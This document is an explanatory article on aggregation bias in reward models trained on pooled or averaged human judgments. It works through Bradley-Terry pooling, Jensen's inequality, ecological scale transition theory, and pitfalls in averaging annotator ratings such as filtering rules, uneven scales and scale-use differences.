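# Aggregation bias when reward models learn from averaged or pooled human judgments

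## How reward models use averaged human judgments

A reward model assigns a number to an AI system's output for how good it is. Developers fit the model to judgments from people, called annotators, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. One reward model usually draws on dozens to thousands of annotators, who do not all want the same thing, so training has to combine their judgments into a single score. Aggregation bias is the distortion that this combining can cause. The learned reward may match no individual annotator, which is perhaps to be expected, but it may also differ from the average of the annotators' own rewards, sometimes by enough to rank two responses in the wrong order.

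### From judgments to a score

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: start with a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. A well-documented example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. The reward model was trained on the pairwise comparisons within each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

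RLHF is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside rewards from checkable answers in mathematics and code, and rewards from rubrics, where a language model grades a response criterion by criterion. AI judges also make many of the comparisons, since a human preference costs a dollar or more and an AI preference less than a cent, by Lambert's 2026 figures. But companies still use human data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

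Annotators mostly give their judgments in one of two forms. A rating scores one response, for example from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). A comparison records which of two responses the annotator prefers. Developers more often train on comparisons, but a comparison contains no score, so they need a rule that connects rewards to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and call r(A) − r(B) the reward gap. Then

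P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a gap of +1 gives it 73.1%, and a gap of −4 gives it 1.8%. Only the gap matters: adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference in two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

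The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the chance that an annotator picks A, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds about one. An annotator with a very strong preference therefore makes almost the same choices as one with a fairly strong preference, which causes much of the trouble with pooling.

To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Suppose A and B meet many times and A wins a share p of the comparisons. For a learned gap d, the average loss on this pair is

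−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

and setting its derivative to zero gives σ(d) = p. The best-fitting gap is thus log(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of A winning. In other words, a reward model with enough data and flexibility reproduces the win rate, whatever mixture of people produced it.

During reinforcement learning, the AI system generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the system toward the higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the AI system directly on the comparisons. DPO leaves the reward implicit but uses the same Bradley-Terry loss.

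### Where the averaging happens

Averaging is most visible in ratings, where several annotators score one response and the developer takes the mean. But annotators use the scale differently. *PEBS* (2026) reports this for a 0–100 scale and proposes a correction for each rater. A 70 from a generous annotator and a 70 from a strict one can reflect quite different opinions, so the mean mixes annotators' scoring habits with their views of the response.

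Developers can also collect several votes on one pair and keep only the majority's choice. This discards the margin, so 2–1 and 3–0 splits produce the same label.

Averaging is harder to notice when one model learns from pooled comparisons, because nobody computes an average directly. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so there was usually nothing to average before training. The averaging happens in the loss function. Each row of the dataset contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the standard loss fits one reward to all the rows regardless of who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the answers but is not given to the reward model. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered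 Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states the assumption behind pooling, that all annotators are identical and every comparison is equally noisy.

Averaging can also happen over time, within one person's judgments. An episode is a whole conversation, task or trajectory, and a moment is one step or turn within it. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Their model adds up the rewards of all the moments in each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. The annotator judges only whole clips, so training has to divide the credit among the moments. They note that leaving out a discount for time assumes the person is indifferent to when things happen. That assumption may be harmless over two seconds, but it is much stronger over a long conversation, because people looking back on an episode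 may not weigh its moments equally. Lambert notes that in multi-turn conversations annotators normally give a preference only on the final prompt.

These forms of averaging can stack. A dataset might pool comparisons from hundreds of people, each of whom judged a whole conversation.

### Random error and lasting disagreement

Two annotators may disagree because one misread a response, or because the responses are so close that either annotator could have chosen differently. This is random error, and the same person might well answer differently if asked again. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things, and then asking them again will produce the same disagreement. Lasting differences between annotators' rewards are called heterogeneity.

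Random error is common. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that labelers disagreed significantly on questions with no clear right answer, even when they understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a purely random answer into their model.

Averaging reduces noise in human judgments because independent errors tend to cancel. The variance of an average of n independent, equally noisy judgments is 1/n of the variance of one. If every annotator has a gap of +1 in favor of A, a single annotator picks A 73% of the time, while the majority of three picks it 82% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Pooling also works, because as comparisons accumulate, A's win rate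 settles at 0.731, which corresponds to log odds of 1, and the reward model recovers the true gap.

When annotators disagree because their preferences differ, averaging has no error to cancel. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the mixed population's win rate, but that win rate need not correspond to the average gap in how much people value the two responses.

The usual statistics do not separate the two causes. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which either cause could produce. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose labels were in the training data. This suggests that the models generalize to similar people. It is weaker evidence about heterogeneity, because each group could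 contain much the same mix of people who disagree, and the researchers had chosen the contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers themselves.

### Which reward to aim for

When annotators differ persistently, "the right reward" can mean several things, including one annotator's reward, which a system serving that person would need. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for this target on the grounds that a single reward for all users optimizes for an "average user" who may not exist.

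An averaged judgment can also mean the mean reward, which is the average, over annotators, of each annotator's own reward for a response. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) adopt this target in *The Sign Estimator* and justify it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports adding up individual utilities. Not everyone will want to weight annotators equally in every case. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve extra weight.

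Averaging rewards across people also requires a common unit. The Bradley-Terry model bases this unit on the randomness of choice, so a reward gap of 1 between A and B is the gap at which someone chooses A 73% of the time. Some variants give each annotator a reliability parameter γ, so that the chance of choosing A is σ(γ × gap). Choices then determine only the product of γ and the gap. An annotator who nearly always picks B might care a great deal, or might have a mild preference and apply it very consistently. Estimating the mean reward from choices makes the substantial assumption that γ is the same for everyone.

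A training algorithm needs a reward for each step to work out which steps of a task went well. These learned rewards can be wrong even with only one annotator, because the data may contain only that person's judgments of whole episodes.

### Seventy annotators against thirty

Aouad and colleagues give an example with two types of user. In one version of it, 70 of 100 annotators mildly prefer response A, with a reward gap (A's reward minus B's) of +1, and the other 30 strongly prefer response B, with a gap of −4. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar situation, in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The minority who need the grant lose far more when the assistant omits it than the others gain.

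| Annotators | Reward gap, A minus B | Chance of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | +1 | 0.731 |
| 30 | −4 | 0.018 |
| All 100 | −0.5 (mean) | 0.517 (pooled) |

The mean gap is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5, so B is better on average. A's pooled win rate is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons reproduces that win rate, so it scores A above B by about 0.07, the log odds of 0.517.

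The reversal comes from the order of two operations. Averaging the gaps and then applying the logistic function gives σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Applying the logistic function to each gap and then averaging gives 0.517, and pooled comparisons supply only this second number. Jensen's inequality is the general statement about such cases. If a function f curves upward (is convex), the average of its values is at least its value at the average:

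E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

Jensen's inequality reverses for a concave function, which curves downward, and becomes an equality for a straight line. Squaring is a convex example. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose square is 4, while the average of their squares is 5. The difference E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) is called the Jensen gap, and a second-order approximation estimates it from the curvature of f and the variance of X.

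The logistic function curves upward below zero and downward above it. When all the annotators' gaps lie on one side of zero, Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. When they lie on both sides, the direction has to be calculated. For example, if 70% of annotators have a gap of +1 and 30% have a gap of −4, their average probability of preferring A is 0.517, but the logistic function of their average gap is 0.378. The difference, called the Jensen gap, is about 0.14 in A's favor.

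Aggregation bias is the difference between what a model learns from averaged judgments and the average of what it would learn from the separate ones. Given enough data, if each of the 100 annotators had a separate reward model, 70 models would learn +1 and 30 would learn −4, for an average of −0.5. The pooled model learns +0.07, so the aggregation bias is +0.57. None of the annotators answered carelessly or dishonestly. The bias comes from pooling their labels, so every label can still fit Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias".

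Training can amplify even a gap of +0.07. Under the standard objective that Rafailov and colleagues analyze, the ideal trained system multiplies its original odds of producing A rather than B by exp(gap / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original system. With β at 0.1, the pooled gap roughly doubles the odds of A, whereas the mean gap would have cut them by a factor of almost 150.

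Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the problem either, because a hundred annotators who were all nearly indifferent, with a gap of +0.07 each, would produce the same win rate on this pair. With more than two responses, the pooled ranking follows the Borda count from voting theory, which is a response's average chance of winning against the others. This ranking can also differ from the order of the mean rewards.

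The size of the bias depends heavily on how strong the minority's preference is. The mean gap turns negative once the 30 annotators' gap falls below about −2.3. The pooled gap never turns negative, because the other 70 alone give A a win rate of 0.7 × 0.731 = 0.512. As Aouad and colleagues point out, the minority's loss can grow without limit while the pooled model continues to choose A. Milder disagreement produces a much smaller error. If the 30 had a gap of −1, the mean gap would be +0.40 and the pooled model would learn +0.37, and few people would correct an error of 0.03.

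## Jensen's inequality and scale transition theory

The error in a pooled reward depends on how much annotators' gaps vary and how sharply the logistic curve bends over that range. Ecologists worked out this dependence before reward models existed because they had the same problem. They can measure how an organism responds to conditions in one small place, but often want to know what happens across a whole forest or stream, where conditions vary.

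*Jensen's inequality predicts effects of environmental variation* (Ruel and Ayres, 1999) gives the example of a forest shrub. A leaf's photosynthesis rises quickly with light and then levels off, so it is a concave function of light. Predicting the shrub's photosynthesis from the day's average light overestimates it by more than 100%.

A made-up example shows how the error gets so large. Suppose a leaf at light level L photosynthesizes at L / (L + 50) of its maximum rate. It spends nine-tenths of the day in shade, at a light level of 10, and one-tenth in direct sun, at 510. The average light level is 60, which would give 55% of the maximum rate. But the leaf reaches 17% in the shade and 91% in the sun, so it averages only 24% over the day. Most of the day's light arrives when the leaf is already close to its maximum and can use little of it. Pooled comparisons lose strong preferences in a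 similar way, because the logistic curve also levels off.

Ruel and Ayres use "aggregation bias" to mean the Jensen gap itself. For reward models, the Jensen gap and the aggregation bias need separate names because they are measured in different units. In the example of 70 annotators against 30, the Jensen gap is 0.14 in win rate and the aggregation bias is 0.57 in reward.

### Predicting a region from its parts

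The ecologist Peter Chesson built a general method on this observation, scale transition theory, and published its outline in 1978 and 1981. *Scale Transition Theory for Understanding Mechanisms in Metacommunities* (Chesson, Donahue and colleagues, 2003) applies it to metacommunities, sets of local communities that exchange individuals. The paper starts from the prediction that regional averages would give, which ecologists call the mean field, and adds correction terms. Each term multiplies a measure of the shape of the local response by the variance or covariance of conditions between places. The sum of these terms is the scale transition.

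Chesson and colleagues give an example with parasitoids, insects whose young develop on a host insect and kill it. The share of hosts that escape falls exponentially as parasitoid density rises, along a curve that bends upward. In the example, one patch has 5% of the average parasitoid density and the other has 195%. If 13.5% of hosts would escape at the average density, about 46% escape across the two patches, because most hosts escape in the patch with few parasitoids. The standard model predicts large swings in population when parasitoids are spread evenly, but enough variation in their density between places can produce a stable equilibrium.

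### Deriving the correction

Let W be the quantity that varies from place to place, m its average, and f(W) the local response. A second-order Taylor expansion replaces f with a parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature at m:

f(W) ≈ f(m) + f′(m)(W − m) + ½ f″(m)(W − m)²

Now average both sides over all the places. The constant f(m) stays as it is. Deviations above and below the average cancel, so the slope term disappears. The average of (W − m)² is the variance of W, which leaves

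E[f(W)] ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) Var(W)

The last part is the scale transition term. It is positive where the curve bends upward and negative where it bends downward, consistent with Jensen's inequality, and its size is proportional to the variance. The formula is exact if f is quadratic. For example, if f(x) = x² and the values are 1 and 3, the second derivative is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula gives 4 + 1 = 5, the true average of the squares.

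When two quantities U and W both vary, the expansion gains a term for how they vary together:

E[f(U, W)] ≈ f(ū, w̄) + ½ f_UU Var(U) + ½ f_WW Var(W) + f_UW Cov(U, W)

Here ū and w̄ are the averages of U and W, and the subscripts mark second derivatives at (ū, w̄). The covariance is the average of (U − ū)(W − w̄), which is positive when U and W tend to be high in the same places. For the product UW, the cross derivative f_UW is 1 and the other second derivatives are zero, so the average of the product is exactly the product of the averages plus the covariance.

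Chesson and colleagues need the covariance because a region's growth depends on how its average individual does, which can differ from conditions in its average place. Write ν for a place's density divided by the regional average density. Weighting each place by ν gives

E[f(W)ν] ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) Var(W) + f′(m) Cov(W, ν)

If individuals gather where conditions are good, the covariance term is positive and the population grows faster than an average over places would suggest.

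### Testing the method in a stream

Melbourne and Chesson (2006), in *The scale transition*, give a procedure with five steps:

1. Write a model of what happens locally.
2. Use the theory to find which combinations of curvature and variation matter.
3. Measure the local curves.
4. Measure the variation between places.
5. Combine the two sets of measurements.

They applied it to algae on the bed of a stream in southeastern Australia, where insect larvae graze. Melbourne, Sears and colleagues (2005), in *Applying scale transition theory to metacommunities in the field*, describe an earlier analysis of the same data. Algae and larvae interact over centimeters, and the researchers wanted to predict algal density over about 42 km of stream. In their local model, algae of density A grow at a rate g(A) and lose f(A)G to grazers of density G, while other algae drift in and out. Over the whole stream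 the drifting cancels, because algae that leave one patch arrive in another. Three corrections remain, where Ḡ is the average grazer density and the derivatives are taken at the average algal density:

½ g″ Var(A) − ½ f″ Var(A) Ḡ − f′ Cov(A, G)

The researchers found g by keeping grazers off some rocks and measuring how fast algae grew from a range of starting densities. They found f by measuring how much the larvae ate at different algal densities. They compared several candidate curves with the data instead of assuming one. Growth fitted the ecologists' logistic model, which is a parabola, not the S-shaped logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model. Grazing followed an S-shaped curve. The researchers estimated the variances and the covariance by sampling algae and grazers at several nested distances with a device 2.4 cm across.

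Melbourne and colleagues found that the stream's equilibrium density of algae was about 41% lower than the average-based model predicted. The curvature of growth had the largest effect, which the curvature of grazing partly offset. The covariance between algae and grazers was too small to matter.

The grazing curve is S-shaped, and algal density varied so much that the quadratic approximation for grazing differed markedly from the exact average. The researchers therefore had to calculate the grazing terms exactly. The approximation was already exact for the growth term, which is a parabola. In reward learning, where the curve is also S-shaped, a quadratic approximation could be similarly inaccurate.

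The variance also needed fixing. In a later correction, Melbourne and colleagues explain that they had counted variation at the scale of the sampling device as real variation between places, when it was error in their fitted model. Removing it and raising the smallest unit to about 10 cm, roughly the scale of a rock, changed the result only slightly. The same mistake could matter much more with annotators, because a reward gap estimated from a handful of choices is very noisy. Anyone who treats all the spread in such estimates as heterogeneity will overcorrect.

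Covariance played a larger part in a study of porcelain crabs on northeast Pacific shores. Melbourne and colleagues predicted from average densities that adult crabs would grow by 24%. But the crabs cluster, so a large share of them live in crowded spots, and the variance term canceled nearly all of that growth. Young crabs prefer to settle near adults, and more larvae arrive at sites with more adults. This positive covariance raised the number of young crabs joining the population, although competition and predation more than offset this increase.

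### From patches to annotators

The method carries over to reward learning almost part for part:

| Part of the theory | Stream | Reward learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local unit | A small patch of rock | One annotator's answer |
| Quantity that varies | Algal density | Reward gap |
| Local curve | Growth or grazing rate | Logistic function |
| Prediction from averages | Rate at the average density | Logistic function of the mean gap |
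| Large-scale quantity | Average rate over the stream | Pooled win rate |

The ecologists could observe the density in a patch and test which curve fitted the data, whereas developers of reward models usually assume the logistic curve and observe only an annotator's choices, not the gap.

The curvature of the logistic function is

σ″(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z))(1 − 2σ(z))

In the 70/30 population the mean gap is −0.5, where σ is 0.378 and its curvature is 0.0576. The majority lie 1.5 above the mean and the minority 3.5 below it, so the variance is 0.7 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 3.5² = 5.25. The scale transition term is ½ × 0.0576 × 5.25 = 0.151, which raises the estimated win rate to 0.378 + 0.151 = 0.529, close to the exact value of 0.517. The correction changes the prediction from A losing most comparisons to A narrowly winning, which is the correct result.

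This close match is partly luck. Adding a cubic term raises the estimate to 0.697, and adding a quartic term then lowers it to 0.485. Further terms wouldn't make the estimate converge, because the Taylor series of the logistic function around −0.5 converges only for gaps within about 3.2 of that point, and the minority's gap is 3.5 away.

The covariance term matters when some annotators label more than others. Pooling weights each annotator by the number of comparisons they label, much as a region's overall growth rate weights each place by its population. Suppose that each of the 30 annotators who prefer B labels twice as many comparisons as each of the other 70. Relative to the average, the label counts are 0.77 for the majority and 1.54 for the minority, and their covariance with the reward gap is −0.81. The slope of the logistic function at −0.5 is 0.235, so the covariance term is −0.19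 and the estimate falls from 0.529 to 0.339. A's exact win rate is 0.402, so the approximation overstates the drop but gets its direction right. B, which has the higher mean reward, now wins, but only because its supporters happened to do more of the labeling.

Differences in consistency can have a similar effect. When annotators differ in reliability γ as well as in their gaps, the win rate is the average of σ(γ × gap), which depends on two varying quantities. With a mean gap of zero and an average reliability of 1, the variance terms vanish and the two-variable formula reduces to

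win rate ≈ ½ + ¼ Cov(γ, gap)

Suppose half the annotators have a gap of +1 and a reliability of 1.5, and the other half have a gap of −1 and a reliability of 0.5. The covariance between gap and reliability is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.625, while the exact value is 0.598. The average gap is zero, but A wins about 60% of comparisons because the annotators who prefer it answer more consistently.

### Where the approximation breaks down

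Chesson and colleagues warn that the approximation works best when variation is small, and that its accuracy should be checked when variation is large. With annotators, it can fail badly. For example, if the gaps have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, the logistic function at the mean is 0.881 and its curvature there is −0.080. The estimate is then 0.881 − ½ × 0.080 × 25, or about −0.12, which is not a probability. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the exact win rate is about 0.65.

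The error comes from the parabola, which follows the logistic curve closely near a gap of 2 but keeps bending downward further away, where the logistic curve flattens out. For an annotator with a gap of −8, two standard deviations below the mean, the parabola puts the probability of choosing A at about −4.2, when the true probability is almost zero.

A population with two equal halves makes the exact answer easy to calculate. In each row below the mean gap is 2:

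| Standard deviation | Gaps of the two halves | Exact win rate | Approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.842 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0 and 4 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| 3 | −1 and 5 | 0.631 | 0.521 |
| 5 | −3 and 7 | 0.523 | −0.119 |

The approximation is excellent up to a standard deviation of 1 and still usable at 2. The correction is also small where the approximation works well. The second derivative of the logistic function never exceeds 0.096 in absolute value, so at a standard deviation of 1 the correction changes the estimated win rate by at most about 5 percentage points.

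The last row also shows that the shape of the distribution affects the win rate. With the same mean and the same standard deviation of 5, two equal groups produce a win rate of 0.523 and normally distributed gaps produce about 0.65. The scale transition term uses only the mean and variance, so it is the same for both populations.

The shape of the population can even determine which response wins. Any population with a mean gap of −0.5 and a variance of 5.25 gets the estimate 0.529. One such population has half its annotators at +1.79 and half at −2.79. Its exact win rate is 0.457, so A loses and the pooled ranking is correct. No population that is symmetric about its mean can reverse the ranking. Suppose the mean gap m is negative. Symmetry lets us pair each annotator at m + x with one at m − x. Because σ(m − x) = 1 − σ(x − m), the pair's two probabilities add up to 1 + σ(x + m) − σ(x −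 m). This is less than 1, because x + m is smaller than x − m, so every pair chooses A less than half the time on average. A reversal therefore needs an asymmetric population, such as one where a minority feels much more strongly than the majority, and the variance does not measure asymmetry.

The correction can also have the wrong sign. The logistic function is convex below zero, so the scale transition term is positive whenever the mean gap is negative. Suppose 80 annotators have a gap of −1 and 20 have a gap of +3. The mean gap is −0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of 0.450. The scale transition term raises this estimate by 0.032, to 0.482, but the exact win rate is 0.406, so the true Jensen gap is negative.

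The reason is easier to see on a graph of the logistic curve, where two groups of annotators are two points joined by a straight line. Their pooled win rate is the height of this line at the mean gap, which depends on the relative sizes of the groups. The Jensen gap is the line's height minus the curve's height at the mean gap. It is positive for every mixture of groups at −4 and +1, because the line between them lies above the curve, and negative for every mixture of groups at −1 and +3, because the line lies below it. A line from −3 to +3 crosses the curve at zero, so the sign depends on which group is larger. The curvature at the mean describes the curve at only one point, so it can't show whether the line is above or below the curve.

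Denny (2019), in *Performance in a variable world*, describes a simple alternative for predicting how animals fare when temperatures fluctuate. The method is to draw many values at random from the distribution of temperatures, apply the response curve to each, and average the results. This works for a distribution of any spread or shape if the sample is large enough, and Denny suggests more than about 30 values. For normally distributed gaps with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, 30 draws would leave a standard error of about 0.07 in the win rate. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 1,600 draws, which a computer can do almost instantly. But the method needs the whole distribution of gaps. Biologists can record temperatures directly, whereas developers have to infer each annotator's gap from choices, and a dataset that doesn't record who made each choice gives them very little information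 for doing so.

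## Averaging numerical ratings across annotators

If annotators could report their rewards as numbers, developers would not have to infer reward gaps from choices. Averaging the reports would give the exact mean reward, without the distortion introduced by a logistic curve.

Developers usually train on ratings by least-squares regression, which minimizes the average squared difference between the model's scores and the annotators' ratings. For one response with ratings s and a score r, the loss is E[(s − r)²]. Its derivative with respect to r, −2E[s − r], is zero when r = E[s], so the average rating minimizes the loss. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression on annotators' utilities converges to the average utility even when annotators differ in ways the model can't observe. In the example of 70 annotators against 30, the regression learns the mean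 gap of −0.5 and ranks B first, unlike pooled comparisons.

This result assumes that every annotator uses the same evenly spaced scale and that the scale is wide enough to record their preferences. Two ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4, so a minority with a true gap of −8 could report only −4. The regression would still learn −0.5, although the true mean gap would be −1.7. The limits of a rating scale compress strong preferences much as the logistic curve does.

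### How public datasets combine scores

In *HelpSteer2*, one of several Nvidia datasets for training reward models, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US annotators score responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. At least three people scored each response, and two more joined if the first three differed by more than 2 on helpfulness. The researchers kept the three annotations that agreed most, then removed about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores differed by more than 2. Together with the vendor's quality checks, this filtering discarded about half of all annotations. The researchers trained reward models on the rest with a squared-error loss.

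Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied a similar rule to graded comparisons, scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They averaged the three closest scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 therefore become 0, and they left the 22% of samples that scored 0 out of training. A comparison with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be excluded because even the closest three span 4 points. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same procedure for more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators.

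The filtering makes sense if disagreement comes from carelessness. In HelpSteer2-Preference, it raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But part of that rise is automatic, since the procedure selects the scores that agree. HelpSteer2 acknowledges that annotators can also differ because of individual preferences.

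When annotators persistently disagree, the filtered label no longer estimates their mean rating. Suppose 70% of annotators would rate a response 3 and 30% would rate it 0, for a mean of 2.1. Under the HelpSteer2 rule, the first three annotators either agree exactly or differ by 3, in which case two more are added. Either way, the three closest scores are identical, so the label is the rating that a majority of five annotators would give. This is 3 with probability 0.837, so the label averages 2.51. A second response, which 60% rate 2 and 40% rate 3, has a mean of 2.4, and the filter barely changes it. The first response therefore gets a higher label on average, although its mean rating is lower.

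### Unevenly spaced ratings

Even without filtering, averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as the same improvement as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose every annotator gives response A a 3, while half give response B a 2 and half give it a 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. Now suppose a 4 is really worth 3.4 and a 5 is worth 3.8, with the lower ratings unchanged. Every annotator's ratings keep their order, but B now has the lower average, 2.9 to 3.

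Some leads survive any such recoding. To find out which, write l_k for the value of rating k and S(k) for the share of annotators who give a rating of k or higher. The mean is the lowest value plus each step up the scale, multiplied by the share of annotators who reach it:

mean = l₁ + (l₂ − l₁)S(2) + (l₃ − l₂)S(3) + (l₄ − l₃)S(4) + (l₅ − l₄)S(5)

| Rating of at least | Share for A | Share for B | B minus A |
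| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0% | 50% | +0.5 |

B's lead is the sum of the last column, with each entry multiplied by the size of its step. B therefore wins only if the distance from 3 to 5 is greater than the distance from 2 to 3. If the last column had no negative entries, no recoding could put B behind. This condition, called first-order stochastic dominance, means that for every point on the scale, at least as many annotators rate B at or above it as rate A at or above it. A response with half 3s and half 5s would dominate A and beat it under any recoding. With only three ratings per response, though, the shares are too rough to check for dominance reliably.

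Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that there is no sure way to detect such errors while treating ratings as ordinary numbers. They recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that opinions follow a normal distribution on a hidden continuous scale and estimate the cut points between ratings. In an example on Kruschke's blog, the two methods rank two movies in opposite orders, and the ordered-probit model fits the ratings much better.

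Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that ordered probit doesn't solve the problem either, because the hidden scale can also be recoded. If opinions X of a response are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, replacing X with exp(cX), for a positive c, preserves the order of opinions but changes their mean to exp(cμ + c²s²/2), which rises with the spread. For example, if one response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the second has the higher mean after recoding once c exceeds one-third. If the response with the higher mean also has the larger spread, −exp(−cX) can reverse the ranking instead, so such reversals are impossible only when the variances are equal.

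Bond and Lang also examined nine prominent areas of happiness research. In all nine, the data failed the conditions for ranking two groups without assuming a particular distribution. Even when a group's answers satisfy dominance, its average happiness can still be uncertain, because people who give the same answer may not be equally happy.

The replies mostly accept the mathematics and dispute how much it matters. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, point out that relabeling can reverse an effect only if the effect has different signs at different points on the scale. In US data, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as national income rose, but the "very happy" share fell about twice as fast, so average happiness on an evenly spaced scale fell slightly. To reverse this,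 the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" would have to be more than 2.11 times the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", and no relabeling makes the reversed effect statistically significant. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost every variable they examined.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how unevenly people use rating scales by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between ratings by its largest possible value. The result is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. People in their experiments used scales nearly evenly. They then recomputed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 60% could change sign under some recoding that preserves the order of the ratings, but only about 25% could under a plausible one.

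By this measure, the recoding that put B behind A has an unevenness of 0.25, and the mildest recoding that could reverse them has an unevenness of about 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur's example scales still look close to evenly spaced at 0.1, so this reversal needs a moderate distortion. Neither study tested ratings of AI responses, and annotators who follow detailed guidelines may space their scores differently. The relative sizes of effects were also much less stable than their signs, which matters for a reward model because training depends on the size of a reward gap as well as its direction.

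Ranking responses by their median rating would avoid the problem, because recoding doesn't change which annotator is in the middle. But the median ignores how strongly a minority feels, and capturing that strength was the main reason to prefer ratings over comparisons.

### Different baselines and ranges

So far all the annotators have used the same scale, even if it was uneven. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tested whether people do this in practice. They asked 3,358 online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, things that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a linear function of everyone else's. Two numbers therefore describe a person's scale use: a shifter, which raises or lowers all their answers, and a stretcher, which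 spreads them out or compresses them.

Shifters and stretchers both varied substantially. About half of the variation in shifters and nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers persisted when the researchers retested people, typically seven weeks later. Adjusting for scale use and random error cut the measured variance in wellbeing by more than half.

For annotators, write a rating as β + α × reward, where β is the annotator's baseline and α is the stretch. If the same annotators rate both A and B, their baselines cancel. The stretches don't, and A's recorded lead is

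E[α × gap] = E[α] × E[gap] + Cov(α, gap)

Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 10 points and stretch that gap by a factor of 1.5 when they rate, while the other half prefer B by 12 points and stretch theirs by a factor of 0.8. The mean preference favors B by 1 point, but the recorded gaps are 15 points for A and 9.6 for B, so A leads by 2.7 on average. Annotators who use more of the scale have more influence over the average, whether or not they care more.

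Baselines matter when different annotators rate different responses. If the developer assigns annotators at random, baselines add noise. In PRISM, a dataset of 0–100 ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, *PEBS* estimates that baselines have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If two equally good responses were each rated by a different group of three annotators, the difference between their average ratings would have a standard deviation of almost 9 points from baselines alone. More annotators per response would reduce this error.

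More data does not correct for differences in annotator strictness if annotators aren't assigned to responses at random. If strict annotators rate all the coding responses and generous ones rate all the essays, the regression learns to score code too low relative to essays, by the difference between the two groups' average baselines. HelpSteer2 avoids this within a prompt by having annotators rate both responses one after the other. But its squared-error loss fits the absolute scores, so score differences between prompts can still include differences between annotators.

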